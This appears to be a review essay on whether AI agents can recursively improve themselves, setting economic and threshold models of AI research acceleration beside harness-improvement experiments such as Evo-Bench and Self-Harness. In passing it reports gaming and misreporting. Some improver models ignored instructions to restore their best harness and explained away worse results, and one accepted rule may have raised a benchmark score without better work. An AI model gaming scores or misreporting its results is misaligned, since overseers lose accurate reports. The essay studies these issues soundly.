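Testing this would require running the new model twice with the same budget, once from a plain harness and once from the harness the old model built. If the run from the plain harness catches up within a few rounds, the earlier search left little of lasting value. If it stays behind, gains carry over from one model to the next. Even then, the restart would be recursive only if the agents' earlier work had helped make the new model better at improving harnesses. To check that, a laboratory would have to train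 a comparison model without the agents' traces and tools and see whether it improves harnesses just as well.

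## The case that acceleration depends on the whole development process

Training a comparison model and testing how well it improves harnesses would take chips, data, engineers and months of work, all of which come from outside the agent. Some researchers therefore doubt that the agent is the right thing to study. They study the whole laboratory, including its people, computers, tests and models, and treat an agent's tools as one part of it.

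In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a laboratory delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. The company thinks this trend, if it goes far enough and "given enough compute", points to a system that can design and develop its own successor. It says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Compute matters because an agent could build itself excellent tools and still have to wait for chips before anyone could train the next model.

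This view predicts neither an explosion nor a plateau. If it is right, an agent's record of building tools can't show how much AI development will accelerate, since the same tools might speed up one laboratory a lot and another hardly at all.

### Why the slowest work sets the limit

Suppose AI makes 60% of the work of developing a model ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A 100-day project would then take 46 days (40 + 6), a speed-up of about 2.2 times. If the 60% took no time, the project would still take 40 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5 times. Better tools for the accelerated part would therefore add little. Making that part a hundred times faster, instead of ten, would save only about five more days, while halving the time for the other part would save 20.

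Progress on one part of the development process can look like general acceleration at first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a growth spurt. In one of their examples, total compute is the sum of what two necessary processes use, so overall efficiency A follows 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If the two start out equally efficient and AI makes only the second a hundred times more efficient, overall efficiency less than doubles. They expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making trained models run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as designing new model architectures.

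The limit of 2.5 assumes that extra work of one kind cannot make up for a shortage of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relaxes this assumption in an economic model of AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research output can rise by at most a factor of (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − ε)), where ε measures how easily one kind of task can substitute for another. With α at 0.6, the formula gives the same 2.5 when ε is 0, about 10 at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, and more than 200 at 0.83, the highest value Tadepalli considers plausible. How much bottlenecks limit AI research in practice is largely unknown.

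### A threshold for the whole laboratory

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the laboratory as a loop. AI helps with research, the research leads to a better AI, and the better AI helps with the next round of research. People can remain inside the loop. The model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Research capability: how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become at the same quality, on a logarithmic scale |
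| r | Baseline pace of research, which rises with staff, money and computing power |
| f(x) | How productive direct work on improvements still is at capability x |
| a | Recursive gain: how strongly an increase in x would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost |
| χ | Operational closure: the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives the development pipeline |
| τ | The delay before the gain returns as higher research productivity |
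| σ | Frontier hardening: how quickly f falls as x rises |

The speed of progress, ẋ, is

ẋ(t) = r(t) × f(x(t)) × exp(Φ(x(t − τ), t)).

Φ is the help that AI gives research. Without it, Φ is zero and progress depends only on the baseline pace and the difficulty of the work. Two further equations describe how the terms change with capability: ∂Φ/∂x = χa and σ = −d ln f/dx.

To find out whether improvements reinforce one another, Burtsev adds a small extra improvement, ξ, to a laboratory already advancing at speed v. The extra improvement then changes according to

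ξ̇(t) = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ).

The negative term is there because the laboratory has used up one of the easier gains, which makes the next one harder. The positive term is the help that the improvement gives to later research, once it has made its way through the pipeline. Which effect wins depends on the ratio

R = χa/σ.

If R is above 1, small improvements grow from cycle to cycle. If it is below 1, they fade.

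For example, suppose a 1% improvement could make later research 3% more productive, but review, failed tests and integration problems waste half of that benefit. Suppose it also makes further improvements 2% harder to find. Then a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, so R is 0.75. If the laboratory used the same AI but kept 80% of the benefit, R would be 1.2. Better testing or faster review could therefore take a laboratory over the threshold even if its agents did not improve. A highly autonomous agent may contribute little if most of its work fails testing.

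With steady resources and no delay, R > 1 is also the condition for progress to speed up. But R doesn't include r, so a laboratory that keeps adding staff and chips can accelerate while R stays below 1. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of recursion. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had recently improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Even that speedup would not be enough to show that R was above 1.

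The delay doesn't appear in R either. It affects how fast the growth happens once R is above 1. Near the threshold, an extra improvement grows at a rate of roughly

λ = vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ),

which is close to zero when R is only just above 1. A laboratory could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. As research gets faster, the rate approaches ln R/τ and can go no higher. With R at 1.5 and a delay of one year, an extra improvement can grow by at most 1.5 times a year, however many chips the laboratory buys. With a delay of six months, it can grow by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times. For gains that have to reach the model's weights, the delay includes the wait for the next training run.

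Growth of this kind can also end. In one version of the model, capability cannot go beyond a frontier X and f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β, where β sets how sharply the work gets harder. This gives σ = β/(X − x), which rises without limit as capability approaches the frontier, so R must eventually fall below 1 if the recursive gain stays bounded. This resembles the sceptics' argument about a fixed search space, except that Burtsev allows a new architecture or scientific idea to move the frontier and start another period of growth.

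Burtsev ran this version with X = 1, β = 2 and a six-month delay, letting χ rise from 0.5 towards 1 as capability grew. The scenarios differ only in the value of a. Each scenario gives the number of years until capability reaches 0.5, which stands for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad competence, and 0.8, which stands for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Recursive gain a | Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
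|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev set the first row so that AGI arrives in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and had no direct estimates of a, χ or β. The dates are therefore not forecasts, and the pattern is more informative. With a at 0.5, R never comes near 1, but AI's help still brings ASI forward by about 22 years. With a at 3, R starts at 0.75, rises just above 1 and is back at about 0.75 by the time AGI arrives. The brief period above 1 would be hard to spot on a chart of capability.

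Even a single laboratory may be too small a unit for assessing acceleration. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's work. Together they have an R of 1.1, so improvements grow across the pair although neither laboratory could sustain them alone. Burtsev lists shared software, published research and staff who change employers among the possible ways that one laboratory's work benefits another. A tool that an agent builds in one laboratory might therefore have its largest effect in another.

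### The returns-to-research condition

Economists have tried to estimate a similar balance from data. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI could do all AI research. They expect that a laboratory could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make progress much faster than today. Progress might then keep accelerating through better software, without new chips, in what they call a software intelligence explosion.

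Whether progress accelerates depends largely on the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. After full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips. If the returns are 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes the same time. If the returns are 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the one before, and therefore twice as long. If they are 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much effort as the one before, so the time falls by 29%.

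With returns of n, each doubling takes 2^(1/n − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling took 12 months and n were 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. No real process could do that, so the formula must fail at some point. It indicates whether progress would begin to accelerate, but not how far the acceleration would go.

Researchers estimate the returns by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli puts the first at 0.92 and the second at 0.86, in logarithmic units, which means that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The result is 1.07. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, have published estimates on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho did so in 2024 using computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill in 2025 using language models and computer vision.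 Davidson and Houlden also studied computer vision in 2025. Tadepalli collects their figures:

| Estimate | Field | Returns | Range | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
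| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 | 1.00–0.59 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The data support the claim in the title of Ho and Whitfill's article, "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments". One of Tadepalli's sources, the falling price of running models at a fixed score on a science test, implies that efficiency grows by 1.17 a year. Another counts only the improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing, and implies 0.09. Using only the first source would give returns of about 1.4, while using only the second would give about 0.1. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures mostly start in late 2022 and the price data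 start in April 2024.

Tadepalli also argues that an explosion requires both high returns to efficiency and rapid automation of new research tasks. If automation is slow, the remaining human work limits the pace of research, and if AI doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work. In 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, efficiency grew fast enough in 56%, the share of automated tasks grew fast enough in 85%, and both did in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

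Cunningham and colleagues start from current conditions instead of assuming full automation. They multiply the returns to research by two other quantities: how much a more capable model raises research effort, and how much better algorithms raise a model's capability. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1. They assume returns of 1 and measure capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On these assumptions, each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate the actual figure has been about 9%, because Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up over a period when the company's models gained 16 points, and 16 successive increases of 9% compound to about a fourfold increase.

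Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the laboratory further below the threshold. They also think the effect of each point has been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current effect. The threshold is just as uncertain. As a rough check, replacing their returns of 1 with Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 lowers the threshold from 15% to about 8%, and the same 9% would then exceed it.

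### Whether more AI researchers could manage with the same chips

All these estimates come from years in which computing power was also growing rapidly, so they may attribute to software some gains that also needed more chips. In a study that Tadepalli uses, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. The study attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefits depend on scale, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for the rest. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers might still find clever algorithms but have no training runs large enough to benefit from them.

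Experiments also need chips, so if every new idea needs a test run, a laboratory with a thousand times as many AI researchers but no extra chips would mostly have more experiments waiting to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, so its 49% figure does not account for this limit.

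Eth and Davidson accept that limited computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but think laboratories could find ways around both. Better algorithms have let experiments and training runs use less computing power, so AI researchers might keep shortening them. This is plausible for tests on small models, but it helps less with improvements that work only at large scale, because small experiments may not reveal them.

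### Organisational limits, and whether AI could remove them

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will determine how fast it transforms society. In medicine, they note, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

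This is a claim about AI's effects on society, so it doesn't imply that research inside laboratories will be slow. But slow adoption by hospitals and companies could slow research by reducing revenue. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. For now, this effect is weaker because laboratories rely mostly on outside investment. Local opposition to data centres has a more direct effect, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

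Kapoor and colleagues also argue, in a point that applies directly to laboratories, that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If humans still have to choose research questions and judge ambiguous results, that work could be part of the 40% that limits the whole project.

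The main reply is that the 40% may shrink as AI learns to do that work too. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast this might happen. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If 40% were left, one doubling would reduce it to 16% and another to about 6%. The greatest possible speed-up in the simple calculation would then rise from 2.5 times to about 6 times after the first doubling and 16 times after the second.

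This reply depends on using a task's length as a measure of its difficulty. An experienced researcher might need ten minutes to decide which of five projects to pursue, and under Tadepalli's model that decision would be among the easiest tasks to automate. The estimate also comes from 96 software and research tasks with measured completion times, which probably include little of the open-ended work that Kapoor and colleagues have in mind. If AI is much weaker at that work than at coding, the human share will shrink more slowly than the time horizons suggest.

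Some bottlenecks are also delays that more thinking can't directly shorten. A training run takes weeks or months even if AI designed it, and a clinical trial has to follow patients for as long as the treatment takes to work. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such delays as permanent, and ask whether simulated testing or different regulation could shorten drug trials.

Agents that build their own infrastructure might contribute most by getting more of their work into the next model. A self-built test suite could let engineers approve a change in an hour instead of a week. This would raise χ and shorten τ in Burtsev's model, but only if the tests caught the bad changes. Otherwise, more changes would reach the next model, but a smaller share of them would be improvements.

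## Can agents find what they lack and build it?

An agent that builds a useful test suite has to notice what is missing, write a fix that works, and then do better work with the fix in place. An agent with the long-output problem could fail at any of these. It could see five timeouts and just allow more time. It could diagnose the problem but write an output trimmer that crashes. Or it could write a good trimmer and then never open the files where the trimmer saves the full output. If the agent's score rises, all three abilities worked together at least once, but a flat score doesn't show which of them failed. The most informative experiments therefore vary one ability and hold the others steady.

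### Writing tools in the middle of a job

Researchers had language models making their own tools by 2023. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a Python function from three worked examples of a task and check it on three more, so that the cheaper GPT-3.5 could reuse it. Another model decided whether each incoming task needed a new tool, and was right about 96% of the time. In *CREATOR*, Qian, Han and colleagues (2023) instructed ChatGPT to write a tool for every problem, decide separately how to apply it, and repair the code if it failed. ChatGPT solved 59.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems this way, compared with 53.9% when it wrote and repaired ordinary programs. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing code and save each working program to a library, from which it could build more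 complex ones. Voyager discovered 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, whereas a version without the library tended to level off in the later stages.

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent make tools in the middle of a job. They took a software-repair agent of about 100 lines that could only run shell commands, and changed its prompts in two places. They added an explanation of how to write a tool as a script to the opening instructions, and a short message after every step asking the agent to review its work and decide whether a tool would help.

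Some of the tools the agent wrote fix weaknesses that are easy to overlook. The standard shell command for replacing text in a file reports success even if the text isn't there, so an agent can carry on as if it had made the edit. The agent's own editing tool prints a warning when the text is missing. While repairing a library catalogue, the agent also wrote a program to convert the catalogue's binary records into readable text, a tool few general toolkits would include.

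Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 31 of 50 problems with no tool-making, 32 when only the opening instructions mentioned tools, and 38 with the reminder after each step. The reminder raised the number of tools only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.3 per problem. Xia and colleagues think it led the agent to write tools that suited the problem. If so, the agent had more trouble noticing what it needed than writing the tools.

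The real effect is probably smaller than these numbers. On the full benchmark of 500 problems, the complete system solved 75.4%, against 70.6% without tool-making, a gain of 4.8 points compared with 14 on the small sample. Xia and colleagues tested the version without the reminder only on the small sample. Tool-making can also reduce performance. With it, the much weaker GPT-5-Nano solved 7 problems instead of 22, because it misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

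Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each problem, so its gains can't accumulate. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes a system that also makes tools while it works, but keeps them in a library and improves them between jobs.

### Nine models improve the same harness

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, tested how well models can diagnose and repair a whole harness. Nine models acted as improvers, each working on a bare harness for a frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Because DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted every task, an improver could not raise the score just by being good at the tasks itself. Each improver had to produce one harness for many kinds of work, whereas agents in the related Meta-Agent Challenge build something from scratch for a particular task.

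The starting harness had one tool for running shell commands and another for submitting an answer. Each improver had up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. It could read the records of earlier attempts, including the graders' feedback, edit any part of the harness, and test the result on 160 validation tasks. Huang and colleagues then froze the final version and ran it on 448 held-out tasks that the improver had never seen.

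The tasks came from five existing benchmarks and covered three kinds of work. In search tasks, agents find obscure facts or answer expert questions. In office tasks, they analyse files and produce documents. General tasks include handling email. Search and office tasks each count for 40% of the overall score, and general tasks for 20%.

| Who built the harness | Search | Office | General | Overall |
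|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
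| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol added 16.6 points and came close to the human engineers' result, which combines three harnesses, one for each kind of work. Search accounts for about 13 of those points. The starting harness had no dedicated tool for searching or reading the web, so most of the gain came from filling an obvious gap.

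Scores on office work were harder to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 3.2 points there, and two of the nine improvers slightly lowered the score. Huang and colleagues think office tasks depend on specialised procedures that are difficult to discover. An agent can tell from a failed search that it needs a search tool, but it can't tell from a poor spreadsheet how an experienced analyst would have checked it. The human engineers' office harness beat the starting one by only 5.5 points.

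Huang and colleagues call it a milestone that GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Max beat the human-built harness on general tasks. But there were only 64 of these tasks, so scores of 59.4 and 56.3 differ by two tasks (38 and 36), which could easily be luck in a single run.

Huang and colleagues' choice of tasks probably makes the gains larger than they would be in ordinary work. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks under 12 different harnesses and favoured those on which better harnesses tended to score higher. This makes sense for a test of harness-building, but many real tasks depend less on the harness. The 12 harnesses came from four models, three of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, later took the top three places. These models may be the best improvers, but the selection could also have favoured tasks that suit the kind of harness they write.

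GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500, whereas GLM-5.2 came within three points of its result for under $40. DeepSeek-V4-Pro added 9.4 points for less than a dollar. These costs cover only the improver, not running and grading the tasks.

### What the models built and what they failed to undo

GPT-5.6 Sol built a router that recognises the type of task and selects suitable prompts and tools. For search, the model wrote tools to find and fetch web pages, and a cleaner that removes scripts and styling but keeps the links. The cleaner does much the same job as the output trimmer. For general tasks, the model added a way to recover from empty or premature replies, a filter that hides passwords and keys, and a guard that stops the agent from sending an email when the task is only to draft one.

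The model wrote two procedures for office work. In one, the agent records the file, page or spreadsheet cell behind each piece of evidence and recalculates the important figures. In the other, it creates a document, reopens it and checks how it looks. Both are sensible, but the model assigned one to each of two benchmarks, which wouldn't help someone with a new office task choose between them.

Huang and colleagues found that the model relied more on overall scores than on working out from the logs why particular tasks had failed. When a change helped one kind of work and harmed another, it handled the two separately instead of looking for a change that would help both. Its planner did little, its conversation record only grew, and its final check approved almost everything. The model was evidently better at noticing that a part was missing than that an existing one worked badly.

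An improver also has to notice when its own change has made things worse. Claude Opus 4.8 undid changes when the evidence went against them, but detailed records of three lower-scoring models show how difficult this can be:

- Qwen3.6-27B raised its validation score from 33.0 to 49.7 by round 10. In round 15 it added a faulty checking step that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, and the score fell to 0.3. Its repairs brought the score back to only 45.4, and it submitted that version, putting most of the remaining gap down to noise.
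- DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 46.5 in round 3, then never scored above 43 again. It dismissed the earlier result as an outlier without rerunning it, and submitted a version that had scored 42.6. During the whole run it looked at the raw records of failed attempts only four times.
- Kimi K2.7 Code reached 45.9 in round 13, tried seven more changes without success, and restored the version from round 13.

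All three had instructions to restore their best version before finishing, but only Kimi did. Qwen's explanation had some basis, since the same code had scored up to 2.2 points apart in different rounds. But the gap it dismissed was 4.3 points, and it had two rounds left to check. Surprisingly, restoring its best version gave Kimi no advantage on the held-out tasks, where the three finished within 0.7 points of one another.

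An improver can also build better working practices into the harness. In one case in *BOXBOX* (2026), a paper on agents that speed up software, the modified harness required alternating measurements of the old and new versions whenever an apparent gain was close to the measurement noise. Other changes let commands run longer before the model had to check on them, and reopened closed shell sessions instead of letting the job fail.

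### Whether improvement stopped early

Huang and colleagues conclude that models quickly find good designs and then make harmful changes, so improvement saturates early. The evidence for this conclusion, which would support the sceptics, is weaker than it first appears.

Part of the argument compares two different scores: the best validation score so far, averaged over the 20 rounds, and the final version's score on held-out tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 led on the first with 51.4, against 50.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but finished slightly behind on the second. A high average shows that a model did well early on, but it can't show that later versions got worse, because the best score so far never falls. The held-out score can't show a decline either, since it comes from different tasks and measures only the final version. A harness that fitted the 160 visible tasks too closely would produce the same pattern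 without any decline between rounds.

Huang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. Identical code can vary by 2.2 points on the validation tasks, so the half-point gap between the top two models on the held-out tasks is weak evidence about which searched better.

The held-out scores of both Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 rose when their limit was raised from 10 rounds to 15, and again from 15 to 20, which is some evidence against early saturation. However, Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 rounds in its main run, so raising its limit to 20 can't have helped it much.

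The best evidence for a plateau comes from the three runs recorded in detail, where performance peaked at rounds 10, 3 and 13. Qwen damaged its harness, DeepSeek barely examined its failures, and Kimi kept trying small variations on the same ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol started from the same harness, with the same model solving the tasks, and scored about seven points higher on the held-out tasks than any of them. The three therefore plateaued well short of what the harness could achieve, more because of how they searched than because there was little left to find.

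### Repairing one's own habits

In the main Evo-Bench experiment, every improver worked on another model's harness. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues had each model repair its own harness, which is closer to what self-building usually means. The model receives the largest and most fixable groups of failures first, along with examples of successful behaviour to preserve and summaries of earlier attempts.

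It then writes several small edits at once, each aimed at a different problem. It has to state which failure each edit targets, what part of the harness the edit changes, what should improve and what might break. The system tests the edits separately, with two attempts at every task, and merges those that pass its acceptance rule for the visible and hidden tasks.

Other systems look for different kinds of weakness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) compares many of them. One, SoL-Pi, searches the records for wasted text as well as failures. Another, ActiveSaddler, concentrates its test runs on groups of tasks that the agent still can't solve.

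Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% | 36.7% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% | 57.0% |

MiniMax's gain was 15 more successes in 128 attempts. On the hidden tasks alone, MiniMax went from 17 to 26 successes in 42 attempts, but the edits had been selected partly using these tasks.

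Most of the successful edits were instructions, and few were tools in the usual sense. MiniMax added an instruction to create the required output file early and improve it later, and a warning for runs that reached 50 tool messages. Qwen added a rule against repeating a failed command unchanged, and a reminder, triggered by tool errors, to create any missing file. In one task, Qwen's original agent wrote the required program, failed several times to edit it, and then deleted it. With the new harness, the agent recreated the program, repaired it and checked its output.

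The same method produced a much larger gain on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. GLM-5's score rose from 44.4% to 85.0% with two new rules. The first was to read every page of a list before changing any records, which is good practice almost anywhere. The second was to return no written answer when a task asked only for an action. This second rule could raise the score without improving the agent's work, since an agent that had completed the task correctly could previously fail for adding an unwanted answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accepted edits may reflect the failures of a particular benchmark.

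### Why writing an update and benefiting from it come apart

A good repair doesn't help a model that ignores it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the ability to write improvements from the ability to benefit from them by varying the improver and the agent independently. Seven models served as the improver and six as the agent solving the tasks. The tasks involved repairing software, using online services, and work that draws on written procedures called skills. The improvers could write skills and, for the online services, also prompts and memories, but they couldn't build new tools.

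Lin and colleagues compared the improvers by averaging the gains each produced in the same three agents. The best and worst improvers differed by at most 3.1 points on each of the three benchmarks. On the skills benchmark, the small Qwen3.5-9B produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, against 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the agent repeatedly failed to select only events marked as finished. Qwen and Opus each wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and the agent completed the task with either one.

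The models differed much more in how well they used the updates. In this table, the scores and gains come from the software-repair benchmark, and the last two columns from the skills benchmark.

| Model solving the tasks | Score before | Largest gain (points) | Runs that loaded a skill | Of those, runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
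| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, often didn't load the skill at all. In one run, it identified the right skill but put the request inside a larger command, so the system didn't recognise it. When the model did load a skill, it tended to follow it less closely as the run went on. Another model scored how closely the agents followed their skills at different stages, from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

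Lin and colleagues argue that the strongest models gained little because they already solved most of the tasks. However, a quarter of the software tasks remained unsolved, so the small gains may reflect the limits of written advice. The pattern was also less clear on the skills benchmark, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 15.1 points, while Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.6 both gained 5.8.

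The finding that all improvers write about equally useful updates also calls for some caution. Two of the three agents in that comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, gained less than three points on software repair even in their best pairings, which left the improvers little room to differ. In Evo-Bench, where improvers could rewrite any of the code, the best and worst finished 10.4 points apart.

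Almost any current model may be able to write advice, but writing a general program takes more skill. Cai and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. GPT-3.5 wrote a working tool for sorting words in all five attempts, but failed all five times to write one for puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them. Yet when given GPT-4's tool, GPT-3.5 solved 99.6% of those puzzles, up from 61.6%.

A harness can make a capable model worse at some tasks. When Huang and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on Evo-Bench, the harness that Qwen3.7-Max built for it raised its overall score from 38.0 to 42.7 but cut its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. GLM-5.2 did better when it improved the harness for itself, reaching 48.4 overall and 80.3 on general tasks. This might mean that a model can best identify what it needs from a harness, but with only one run of each, the evidence is weak.

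### Who decides what to improve

In nearly all these experiments, people told the agents to improve something. The Evo-Bench instructions told each model it was a "harness research engineer" whose goal was to raise the score on the held-out tasks. They also laid out the steps of each round and asked for explanations that a test could disprove. Xia and colleagues wrote the reminder that made their agent consider new tools. In *Self-Harness*, a fixed program collects the failures and prompts the agent for repairs. The agents worked out what was wrong and how to fix it, within an aim, starting point and tests that people had chosen.

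Voyager had more freedom, since GPT-4 proposed its next task based on its surroundings, possessions and past achievements. When Wang and colleagues replaced these choices with random ones, the agent discovered 93% fewer items. GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. People still wrote the overall goal, which was to discover "as many diverse things as possible".

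*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment that gave agents no task. The agents could only manage their own memory and exchange messages with an operator, so the experiment can't show whether they would build tools for themselves if they could.

Relying on a person to write the instruction to improve may do little to slow progress, because one prompt can serve for thousands of runs. Tests of whether an agent has improved are much harder to supply. Evo-Bench's improvers learned from 160 graded tasks that Huang and colleagues had selected with great effort. Without those tasks, the improvers would have had no score to guide them. An agent that chose its own improvements in everyday work would also need a way to tell whether they had worked. Voyager used a second copy of GPT-4 to judge each attempt, and removing that judge cut the number of items discovered by 73%.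 The judge also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

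## Are better agents also better at improving agents?

An agent that edits its own harness makes each change using the harness it built in earlier rounds, so a better harness may also help it find and write the next change. A rising score isn't enough to show that this happens, because the score can also rise for many rounds when the system making the changes (the improver) stays the same. The most useful experiments compare an improver that changes with a fixed one, or have different improvers work on the same agent.

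### The simplest case

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, had a coding agent rewrite its own code over 15 rounds. In each round, the best agent so far read an archive of earlier versions and their test results, chose an improvement and wrote it into a new version, which then took the same tests. Half of an agent's rating came from the share of tasks it solved, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. An agent that ran past five minutes on a task lost half its credit for that task.

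The agent's first version could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. The agent soon wrote tools for changing part of a file, and in round 9 it added one that finds where a program defines a function or variable. Its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have screened for unsolvable tasks, rose from 17% to 53%. The run cost about $7,000.

Progress was uneven, with scores of 44% in round 12, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. Chance alone could move a score on 50 tasks by about seven points, so some of this variation is noise. Robeyns and colleagues also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, it tended to keep proposing variations on it.

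Part of the gain came from speed. The five-minute limit held down the first version's score, and Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early improvement to faster, cheaper file editing. An agent can finish more tasks this way without getting better at diagnosing bugs. In a second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the agent improved very little. The reasoning model o3-mini, which the agent could call, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the first version of the whole agent averaged 76%. Some of the reasoning aids the agent added may even have interrupted o3-mini's own reasoning.

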